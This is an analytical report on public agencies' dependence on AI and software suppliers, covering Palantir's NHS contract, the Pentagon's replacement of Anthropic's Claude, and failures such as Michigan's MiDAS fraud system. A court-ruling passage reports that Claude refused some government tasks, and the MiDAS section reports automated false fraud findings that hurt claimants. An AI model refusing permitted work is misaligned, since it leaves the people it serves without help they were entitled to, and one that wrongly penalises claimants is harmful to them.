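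Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, cites the case to argue that organisations wrongly expect abilities to return by themselves once they remove an AI system. They may lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in human judgement. Little is recorded about such losses, even in Frimpong's own examples. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that was biased against women, but no independently verified account shows how it had affected recruiters' judgement. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is far better documented, but Frimpong's account covers the harm to families, the loss of legitimacy and the slow compensation, and doesn't measure how well officials could identify fraud without the algorithm.

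### From doctors and pilots to public agencies

None of these studies tested fraud investigators, police analysts or epidemiologists, so applying the results to them depends on how similar the work is.

Fraud investigators may lose more skill than the doctors did. A doctor using AI still looks at the whole bowel, including everything the tool doesn't mark, but an investigator who works only from alerts no longer practices searching. Investigators' skill is also mostly reasoning, which pilots seem to lose first. But an investigator has time to reread a file or ask a colleague, while a doctor has a few minutes with a moving image and a pilot may have seconds.

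Police analysts who watch live video work much more like doctors performing colonoscopies, because the software marks things on a picture that they can also search themselves. If they behave like the Polish doctors, their attention might drop on days when the software is off. This applies to noticing a fight or an abandoned bag, but not to matching passers-by against a watchlist of thousands, which no officer could do unaided.

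The pilots are probably the better comparison for epidemiologists, such as those who interpret the alerts at Canada's disease-warning network. To notice that a cluster of pneumonia is odd, epidemiologists need to know what is currently normal for that place and season. If software selects the reports they read, they may stop keeping that knowledge up to date, even though they can still analyse an outbreak once somebody points it out.

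The colonoscopy method would be very hard to copy in a benefits office. Doctors found an adenoma in more than a quarter of the Polish patients, so 1,443 examinations were enough to detect a fall of about a fifth. If investigators working without the system find fraud in one ordinary claim in 1,000, the office would need about 350,000 claims from before the system arrived and as many from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the same proportional fall. At 20 claims a day each, its 40 investigators would need nearly two years to check each set. A test like the pilots' simulator, using prepared files in which the examiner already knows where the fraud is, would need far fewer cases.

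## Cases of agencies that came to depend on one supplier

Skill loss is hard to observe inside a public agency, but dependence on a supplier is easier to trace through contracts, price rises and parliamentary hearings. Some of the fullest records concern the British state and Palantir, the US company whose software runs Maven.

### From a £1 contract to a national platform

Palantir began working for the National Health Service (NHS) in 2020, when it ran a store of Covid-19 data under a secret £1 contract, according to the campaigner Dark (2026) in *Palantir’s UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals*. At that price, and in the middle of a pandemic, officials had little reason to spend months comparing suppliers.

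The pandemic also gave the NHS a better national picture of its data than it had before. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told MPs that this was part of the appeal of a permanent platform, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). After an earlier national IT programme ended badly, the NHS invested in selected hospital trusts, which left others struggling with basic systems. A product that every trust could use offered the struggling trusts a way to catch up.

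In November 2023, NHS England gave a group led by Palantir the contract for the Federated Data Platform, worth up to £330 million over seven years. NHS England called the procurement process "rigorous", according to Engadget's *The UK will review its NHS contract with US software firm Palantir*. Palantir's three years of earlier NHS work presumably helped its bid, but it might have won without that work.

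The platform draws data on referrals, beds, operating theatres and discharges from hospitals' separate systems. Much of what it does is scheduling and record-keeping, not monitoring, but any monitoring tool a trust builds on it will depend on the same supplier.

Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told the MPs that Palantir's platform is an "off-the-shelf, all-in-one product". His organisation built its system from several technologies, so it can replace one without ruining the rest. Trusts that used to rely on spreadsheets and written records benefit most from Palantir's product. Hennessy agreed with the committee's chair that such organisations are also the most likely to get stuck with it.

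### What the NHS could take with it

Ministers and Palantir answer the charge of lock-in partly by saying that the NHS controls the data. The health minister Baroness Merron told the House of Lords that the data remain "firmly under NHS control" and that Palantir acts only on NHS England's instructions (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). Palantir said that using the data for any other purpose would be illegal and "technically impossible".

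These assurances are mostly about privacy, and control of the data doesn't by itself make it easy to leave.

According to a written answer by the Department of Health and Social Care (2026), the contract includes an exit schedule, measures to keep services running during a transition, and terms on intellectual property rights in products that the NHS builds. The department accepted that another supplier could in principle provide equivalent functions, though switching would take "planning, time, and resources".

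Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, is much more critical of the contract. According to TechRadar's *Government considers break clause in Palantir’s £330 million NHS data contract*, he says that the NHS is paying for a subscription that will leave it with no software, "not one line", and that Palantir keeps the rights to specially written software and know-how. Both accounts may be partly right, because the NHS could own the products its staff designed while Palantir owns the tools those products need to run.

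Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault in which each trust has its own deposit box. Staff can use the vault's tools or bring some of their own, but if the NHS moves to another vault, it has to leave the first bank's tools behind. Staff would know what they had built but might not fully understand the tools they had used.

Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, described two parts of the platform that affect how easily the NHS could change supplier. One is a common format for data such as dates and medical terms, which the NHS calls its canonical data model. If the NHS owns that format, another supplier can read the data. The other is Palantir's "ontology", a set of terms and the relations between them, such as the relation between a patient and a bed. Shadbolt said there were alternatives to the ontology, but asked how easily the NHS could separate its descriptions of patients,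 procedures and workflows from Palantir's software. He advised MPs to get a warranty that the NHS's model contains no supplier's intellectual property. He gave this advice two and a half years after the NHS signed the contract. The warranty would have been much easier to get while several companies were still competing for the work.

### Whether the product is worth the dependence

Dependence on a very good product might be acceptable, and the government argues that the platform works. By June 2026, 168 trusts had signed up. In *Palantir* (2026), a written answer to an MP, Department of Health and Social Care ministers credited the platform with helping more than 100,000 additional patients to have procedures since March 2024 and reported a 14% fall in discharge delays for patients who had stayed more than a week.

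Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, put the return at £5 for every pound spent, with £150 million of benefits by the end of the decade, according to The London Economic's *Ministers look to scrap Palantir's £330m NHS contract*. Together, those figures imply spending of £30 million, less than a tenth of the contract's maximum value, so they must leave out much of the cost or cover only part of the programme. *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS's fragmented governance problem?*, a TechRadar comment piece by a software company's security chief, attributes a much less favourable estimate to a government projects authority, with a lifetime cost of £1.1 billion and benefits of £808 million, or about 73p for every pound spent.

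Neither side has good evidence of what would have happened without the platform. The Health Foundation, a think tank, found "no noticeable improvement" at hospitals using the discharge tool compared with those that didn't, according to The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*. NHS England has since removed claims that the platform caused shorter waiting lists and more procedures, according to a Register report reposted by SoylentNews. Imperial College London is running an independent evaluation, but its final report is due in 2029, probably too late to influence the choice of the next supplier.

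The extent of the dependence is also disputed. The Week relays a report that 52 of the 139 trusts "live" on the platform in June 2026 had not used any of its applications. Those trusts, 37% of the total, would presumably lose little if the platform disappeared. Critics sometimes argue both that hospitals barely use the platform and that the NHS can't escape it. Both claims could be true if a minority of trusts have reorganised their work around the platform and have no alternative.

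### A right to leave without time to use it

In June 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined dependence on suppliers across government in *Rewiring the state* (2026). The report lists vendor lock-in among four barriers to a digital state and describes the government as "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers, including Microsoft and Amazon. The committee considered Palantir the most concerning example. In a notice published with the report, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), it called the company's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness". The MPs urged ministers to use a break clause in 2027 and either develop a replacement in-house or find a British supplier. They also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir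 exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

The contract's seven years consist of an initial three-year term and options to extend by two years, one year and one year, so "break clause" is a slightly misleading name. As the MP Ben Coleman pointed out at the June hearing, the contract would end in 2027 unless the government chose to continue it. Officials would have to give about 90 days' notice, so they would have to decide by December 2026.

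The Health and Social Care Committee joined the call in July and asked ministers to prepare a replacement by March 2027. In October the government agreed to develop a strategy against lock-in but neither promised to use the break clause nor ruled it out, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). A ministerial review then concluded that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

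On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith announced a two-year extension of Palantir's NHS contract, to 2029, calling it "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told MPs the government would start procuring a new contract in the second half of 2027 and that the procurement would take 18 months.

By that estimate, the government would have needed to start looking for a replacement by September 2025 to have a new contract in place by March 2027, and earlier to leave time for moving the trusts across. When the first committee called for an exit in June 2026, the NHS still had the legal right to leave in March 2027, but it was at least nine months too late to do so in an orderly way. An agency that wants to be able to leave a supplier therefore has to start preparing well before the contract allows it to go.

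*One end date is not an exit*, by the commentator europeanpowell, reports that the campaign group Foxglove says the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after it ends. If so, the government could have let the contract expire in March 2027 and still had support until March 2029, the month the extended contract will end. The two routes might differ a lot in price and in what Palantir would have to provide, so it's hard to say which would have been better for patients. But the option of bridging support weakens the argument that ministers had to choose between an extension and a four-month rush.

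The new timetable is tight too. An 18-month procurement that starts in July 2027 would finish in January 2029, two months before Palantir's contract ends. One that starts in October 2027 would finish after the contract ends. The original contract has two more one-year options, which would be tempting to use if the replacement were late.

Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS". Writing for Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) objected in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have told the company its contract was ending but instead continued it for two more years. Frith didn't say whether Palantir could bid for the new contract. Excluding Palantir would guarantee a change of supplier, but it would also remove a competitor that might push the price down.

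### Small first contracts elsewhere in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police had a contract with Palantir for less than £500,000 and wanted to sign a new one for £50 million. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked the new contract in May 2026 after his policing office found that the force had broken procurement rules. Dark writes that no other supplier had a chance to make a better offer. Mosley accused the mayor of "putting politics over public safety", and Palantir began legal action, as The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports.

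Dark calls the rise a hundredfold mark-up, but the prices alone do not establish that, because a force might well pay far more to put a system into wide use than to try it out. Without a rival's bid, though, neither the force nor the mayor could tell how much of the £50 million was for extra work and how much reflected the supplier's position as the incumbent. Greenstein studied this problem in federal offices that bought mainframes without competitive bidding.

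Palantir's work on Homes for Ukraine, a scheme to house refugees, also started cheaply. The company provided its software free in 2022, and the price rose to more than £10 million within two years. The housing ministry then replaced it with an in-house system, which it says saved millions. In 2023 the government's chief commercial officer, Gareth Rhys Williams, said publicly that offering services at little or no cost to gain a foothold was "contrary to the principles of public procurement".

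The Ministry of Defence signed a three-year agreement with Palantir in 2022, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). On 30 December 2025 it signed a new one without a competition, for £240.6 million, more than three times the value of the last. According to europeanpowell, the legal ground was an "absence of competition for technical reasons". That may be accurate, since a rival can't easily connect to a system that another company has spent years fitting to a ministry's data. But each contract awarded without a competition helps to justify the next if the technical reasons come from earlier purchases.

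Europeanpowell also passes on a report that Britain's electricity grid operator decided it could not hold a competition because its critical processes relied too heavily on Palantir. The account is third-hand, so it needs caution, but if it is right, the operator admitted its dependence unusually plainly.

Holding a competition doesn't prevent dependence on one supplier if only one company bids. Computer Weekly reports that Amazon was the sole bidder for a ten-year, £472 million cloud contract with Britain's tax authority in March 2026.

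### AI for a dollar in the US government

In August 2025 the General Services Administration offered every US executive agency ChatGPT from OpenAI and Claude from Anthropic for $1 each, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. These products are general assistants, but an agency can use them to read reports or sort cases, which is close to monitoring. Procurement lawyer Michael Garland wrote for Federal News Network that by May 2026, 3.4 million government users had gained access to AI through such deals, somewhat more than the estimated size of the whole federal workforce. The figure counts users with access, so it gives little indication of how many agencies rely on the tools.

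The price covered the chat interface for staff but generally not programming access, which lets an agency's own software send work to a model. Agencies need that access to build a layer that can send the same task to any of several suppliers. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, filed protests with the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contracts. He argued that the deals were "100% designed to get people locked in". The office dismissed the protests in December for lack of jurisdiction, without considering whether he was right.

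Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warns that the low price of discounted AI tools would lead agencies to adopt them faster and on a larger scale, and could leave the government reliant on a few companies when something goes wrong. Garland is more concerned about contract renewal. He cites the Department of Veterans Affairs, which agreed in April 2025 to pay Microsoft $930 million a year. That bill covers software for a very large department and has grown over decades, so it can't be used to predict what AI will cost, but it does show how expensive a supplier can become when it rarely faces a real rival.

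He also argues that agencies will find it hard to move their work to another supplier. They can take documents and chat logs, but customised models, search indexes and automated agents depend on the original supplier's platform. This is true of customised versions of closed models, such as those in the dollar deals. An agency that customises an open model can usually run it on another company's computers, though it would still have to rebuild its connections to other systems.

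Cheap trials also let an agency compare products before paying full price for any of them. For $2.47, it could give its staff all three and find out which works best on its own cases, which is better evidence than a sales presentation. When the offer ends, the agency can bargain with three companies whose products its staff already know. The Metropolitan Police, by contrast, had tried Palantir's product and would have had no rival offer to compare with it.

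The agency gets this benefit only if it compares the products. If each team picks a favourite and builds its habits around it, the agency ends up with three incumbents. Without programming access, staff can't run thousands of past cases through each model automatically, which makes a fair comparison harder. But the lack of access also limits how deeply anyone can build the assistants into other systems. Lock-in from these deals in the first year would therefore probably come from staff habits, which are easier to change than a database.

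### French intelligence

France's domestic intelligence service bought Palantir's software as an emergency measure after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, and used it for years. The country's intelligence agencies have since replaced it with a product from the French company ChapsVision, according to The New Arab. Because of secrecy, outsiders cannot tell what the replacement cost or whether analysts now miss things that the old system would have flagged.

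### Comparing the routes into dependence

These agencies became attached to a supplier in several ways, and the NHS went through all of them.

| Route | Example | How it makes leaving harder |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency purchase | NHS Covid-19 data store | Officials have no time to compare suppliers, and the winner gains experience that rivals lack |
| Low first price | Homes for Ukraine; the dollar deals | Staff get used to the product before the agency faces its full price |
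| Custom integration | NHS platform; Ministry of Defence | Workflows built with the supplier's tools don't move easily |
| Lack of in-house staff | NHS trusts that relied on spreadsheets | Nobody can build an alternative or judge one |

A low first price doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make an agency dependent on a supplier. The NHS and the housing ministry both started with Palantir for £1 or less, but the ministry left within a few years and the NHS will have stayed for about nine. The ministry's system served one scheme, and the ministry had staff who could build a replacement. The NHS has to move more than a hundred trusts, many of which had little to go back to. This suggests that integration and staffing matter more than the opening price. That fits the economic theory, in which a cheap first contract is a result of switching costs and not their cause. But the two cases differ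 in too many ways to establish this.

An agency can correct a rushed purchase at the first renewal if it has used the time before then to learn what it needs and to hire people who can run a competition. The NHS went out to tender in 2023, but it bought a single product that covered everything. Greater Manchester shows that buying the parts separately was possible, at least for an organisation that had been working on its own system for years.

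These cases do not show how often cheap or urgent purchases end in dependence, because journalists have little to write about when an agency tries a product, dislikes it and leaves at the end of the year. Suppose 100 agencies accept a cheap trial and 10 become dependent. If journalists write about 8 of those 10 and only 2 of the other 90, 80% of the published stories are about dependence, although the true rate is 10%.

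The supplier also affects how well a case is documented. Palantir's founders and its work for the US immigration authorities attract campaigners, who find contracts that would otherwise go unread. In *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, Bill McCluggage, a former director of IT strategy at the Cabinet Office, argues that the bigger story is the Microsoft software on every civil servant's desktop. This would mean that the dependence most written about is not the largest.

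Researchers could reduce this bias by starting from a full list of contracts and following each one to its end, whether or not anybody complained. Europeanpowell's list of 34 British contracts, extensions and trials with Palantir is a start. The same article names some agencies that left, including five police forces in the East Midlands that ended a trial. But it attributes these exits to public pressure, so departures that nobody campaigned for may still be missing. The list also covers only one supplier and, like Greenstein's mainframe records, can't show which agencies stayed because they had no choice.

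## Cases of withdrawal and failure

An agency learns how much it depends on a system when it has to do without it. The Pentagon had to do without the language model Claude after a dispute with the model's developer, Anthropic, in early 2026. Four older cases, from policing, public health and unemployment benefits, went very differently.

### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put an advanced AI model on the US government's classified networks, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The company wrote in a court filing, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. Six months later the department insisted on having the model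 for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon objected to any supplier restricting lawful uses. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and not operational decisions. The company argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

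CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the Pentagon also argued the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited. If so, the exceptions would have added few restrictions. But laws change, and someone has to decide whether a particular use is prohibited. A written exception gives the supplier some say in that decision, which is presumably why the two sides fought so hard over it.

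In February, military officials warned Anthropic that they might cancel its contract, label it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use its products without its approval. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The two threats do conflict, but an agency can sensibly hold both views of a supplier it depends on and doesn't trust.

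Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was. In early March, no other AI company had models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

### A six-month deadline that became seven

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider. On 28 February, the US and Israel attacked Iran, so the military had to replace Anthropic's Claude while using it in a war.

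On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, had priority. Davies would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists", which comes close to a definition of dependence. Only she could approve them, so a list of her approvals would show where the department thought it couldn't manage without Claude.

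Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. The BBC found it unclear why the Pentagon had missed the August date, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) had given a partial explanation in July. Davies had issued a second memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that a federal judge in California ordered the government at the end of March to withdraw that label. The order may explain the new wording.

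Passing the order down then took up much of the time. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice that set a deadline of 1 September for removing Anthropic's products. When the notice went out, 98 of the 152 days between the April memo and that deadline had passed, although some contractors had heard earlier. An agency that allows six months to stop using a supplier may therefore give the people who do the work less than two.

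Contractors also had to find where they used Claude before they could remove it. Software companies build on each other's products, so a firm may not know that a tool it uses relies on Anthropic's model. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that contractors might find it hard even to rule out open-source code that came from Anthropic. He expected a "flurry" of requests for exemptions.

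### What staff lost

An official told Reuters, in a report that Military Times republished, that some staff had gone back to working by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel for jobs they had given to Claude, like searching large datasets. Developers were going to lose the AI agents they had built to sift data, and many had written software with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. One contractor said that career IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

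A spreadsheet is a workable fallback for a single query, but not at the pace of the Iran war. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day. Language models let it process five times as many as before, according to GZERO Media (2026). If both figures are right, the same staff would process about 200 a day without language models.

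Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, Clubic reports. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. Planning 1,000 strikes every day by the old method would require 14 such teams working at once, or about 700 planners. The figures are Palantir's own for its platform, Maven, and much of the saving may come from parts of Maven other than the language model. Even so, the military would have trouble finding that many planners or restaffing its old Iraq war cell.

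Losing speed might also have benefits. Bloomberg reported that a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 123 children, and that US Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputes this account and thinks human error is the likely cause. He has referred questions to the investigation's final report, which was not yet out when he spoke. Amodei said in June that he didn't know whether Claude had played any part. If Bloomberg is right, the strike is an example of automation bias, and having more people do the planning might have helped prevent it.

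The Pentagon mostly replaced Claude with other models rather than with people. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reported that by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, for its classified networks. This was in line with its new policy of using several suppliers. The episode is therefore good evidence of how quickly the military could swap one model for another, but it offers little evidence of whether the military could manage without any.

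### How long the replacement should have taken

Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said in the same Reuters report in Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

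The Pentagon says the whole job took about seven months. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or the Pentagon may have shortened its approvals. Shorter approvals could mean officials cut out pointless delay or tested the new models less thoroughly. An agency that wants to copy the Pentagon's timetable would need to know whether the testing was less thorough.

Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain the seven months either. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. A chief information officer at another federal agency planned to do the same, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. An office that thinks the ban might end has reason to wait, since it might not have to switch at all. On the other hand, few agencies have a cabinet secretary pressing them to finish, so an ordinary replacement might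 take longer.

### Conflicting accounts of the end

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago", Vincent reported. Sankar also said that Palantir had already replaced Claude in Maven and that operations hadn't suffered.

People familiar with the matter, including former defence officials and contractors, gave the BBC a different account. They said the department was still using Claude around the end of September, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. When the BBC asked about this, an official replied on 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order and six days after the final deadline, that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk received the same statement.

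The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Michael's figure implies that Claude still had 10% of the work in September, but he didn't explain what the percentage was based on. A department that has moved nine small programmes out of ten has moved 90% of its programmes, even if most of the work is in the tenth.

The conflicting accounts of Maven are harder to explain, because Michael said that *all* of its work had moved. Some of the BBC's sources may have been describing the platform as it was earlier in the year, since at least one had learned about it from a demonstration by Palantir. Alternatively, the new models may have taken over Maven's main functions while Claude remained available for others. Michael and Sankar had reasons to make the change look easy, whereas contractors who had built products on Claude had reasons to emphasize its difficulty. The dates of Maven's last requests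 to Claude would settle the question, but outsiders cannot check them.

Even the October statement may not be final. Asked on television on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes him, adds that in May he had called Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, "a separate national security moment". Unlike the October statement's "ceased the use", his November answer leaves room for uses of that kind.

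It is also unclear whether the new models are as good. In March a contractor called Claude the best available and complained that Grok, a model from xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Both could be right, because all these models had changed since March. In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) still described it as unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

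One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on the Pentagon's general AI platform, where staff couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email. Restoring Claude there would not have removed those restrictions. A fair test would give the old and new models the same past intelligence files and compare their output with answers that analysts had already confirmed.

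### Two courts and a supplier's power

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. That designation alone was enough for the Pentagon to keep excluding Claude.

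The Washington ruling is partly about dependence. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make an important operation fail. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited times when Claude had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

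Almost every supplier of a closed model, including those that replaced Anthropic, trains the model and can update it. Several of them have said their technology won't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the same dispute could return. The Pentagon has more protection with a model whose trained parameters are public, because it can keep running its own copy whatever the supplier does. Sankar named one such model, Nvidia's Nemotron, among Claude's replacements.

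Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) argued that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

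Civilian agencies, meanwhile, are buying more of Claude. A purchasing agreement of 27 October gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount and charges them by use, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. It builds on an offer of Claude for $1, which was due to expire on 31 October. Agencies whose staff learned to use Claude almost for free do not yet know how much they will pay to keep it.

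### How dependent the Pentagon was

Michael has conceded that the Pentagon made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", regardless of any dispute with the supplier. For example, he said, the military would have been left with inferior tools if the model had fallen behind its rivals.

How quickly the Pentagon might need to stop using the product determines whether this reliance amounted to dependence. In March it could not stop at once, since it kept using the product in a war even though its own chief information officer had called it an unacceptable risk. By October it could, if its statement is accurate. Seven months might be acceptable for replacing a model that has merely fallen behind, but it would be far too long if the model had developed a dangerous fault or an enemy had tampered with it.

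Anthropic also made the exit easier. Amodei had offered in February to "work to enable a smooth transition to another provider", and Claude kept working while the military looked for alternatives. The military would not have that time if a supplier went bankrupt or switched off its service. The Pentagon has therefore shown that it can leave a supplier that keeps the service running, which is easier than coping with a sudden loss.

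Google was the main partner on Maven when the project began in 2017 but withdrew a year later after thousands of its employees protested. Toh and Mullins recount that Palantir soon took over and now owns a platform that the government paid to develop. Replacing Palantir would probably be much harder than replacing Google was then or Claude was this year, because staff and allied forces now work in Palantir's software, whichever language model it uses.

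### New York's police and their own analysis

The New York Police Department tried to stop using Palantir's software in 2017, after about five years as a customer. William Alden described the resulting dispute for BuzzFeed News in *There's a Fight Brewing Between the NYPD and Silicon Valley's Palantir* (2017). The police had built a replacement called Cobalt with IBM, and they still had the records they had fed into the software, such as arrests and number-plate readings. They also wanted the analysis the software had helped produce, which linked people and crimes across those records.

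According to Alden's sources, Palantir supplied a file but not a way to translate it into a format Cobalt could use, because it thought providing one would expose its intellectual property. The department had kept all its evidence but risked losing several years of conclusions drawn from it.

The police agency could probably have continued its work even if it had lost the links in its data. Its replacement system was ready before it left the old one, and it still employed analysts who could redo the links that mattered to open cases. This would have taken time, and the analysts might have missed a connection that a retired colleague had once found. The loss would have been a very large filing problem more than a breakdown in policing, because the agency still had the raw data and the people to work on it.

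### Canada's silent alert network

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network uses software to find news reports and analysts to judge which ones are important. For years it sent alerts about possible outbreaks to health officials in Canada and abroad. In *'Without early warning you can't have early response'* (2020), Grant Robertson of the Globe and Mail found that these alerts had stopped in May 2019, about seven months before the first reports of COVID-19. He attributed this to a rule that analysts needed approval from senior managers before sending an alert.

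Both the software and the analysts were still working. An independent panel appointed by the health minister found in 2021 that the network had picked up the reports of pneumonia in Wuhan at the end of December 2019 and had told officials in Canada. The network did not send an international alert.

Canada had kept people who could do the work but had taken away their authority to act on it. Alerts resumed in the summer of 2020, after a gap of more than a year. Restoring them took a change in management practice, not new technology or lengthy training.

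An alert from the Canadian network might not have changed much, because ProMED, another disease-reporting network, posted a warning about Wuhan on 30 December and the World Health Organization was asking China about the outbreak within days. Other countries had a substitute, which limited the damage from the missing alert.

### Michigan's fraud system

The unemployment agency in Michigan had much less to fall back on. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in benefit claims and could decide on its own that a claimant was guilty. The agency cut about a third of its staff around the same time, as Robert Charette recounts in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article for IEEE Spectrum. He gives the state's later figures for the period up to August 2015:

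| Who decided | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 of the findings were false. People lost benefits and faced penalties of up to four times the sum in dispute, and some went bankrupt. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only about 22,000 of the automatic decisions.

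Human involvement seems to have helped, though not nearly enough, and the comparison isn't fair because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Staff who see a case only after a computer has marked it as fraud may defer to the computer, and an agency with a third fewer people has less time to check each case again. The table can't separate these causes from errors in the data.

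Automatic findings of fraud continued for nearly two years. The agency could end them by changing a rule and having staff review the cases, so it was able to manage without them once it chose to. But staff cuts had left it with fewer people to check old findings, answer claimants and return money. This made the system's errors harder to correct, whether or not the cuts had helped cause them.

### Google Flu Trends

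Google Flu Trends was wrong for years but did much less harm. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already tracked flu through doctors' reports, but its figures arrived one or two weeks late, while Google's were available almost immediately.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 they were about double the official figure. A simple projection from CDC data was more accurate, even when the data was two weeks old. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

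The CDC had never stopped collecting reports from doctors, so nobody had to replace anything. Those reports had also revealed the errors. If the CDC had closed its network in 2010 to save money, officials would have seen estimates of a severe flu season in early 2013 and might have moved vaccines and hospital staff in response. They would have had no comparable national figures to reveal the mistake.

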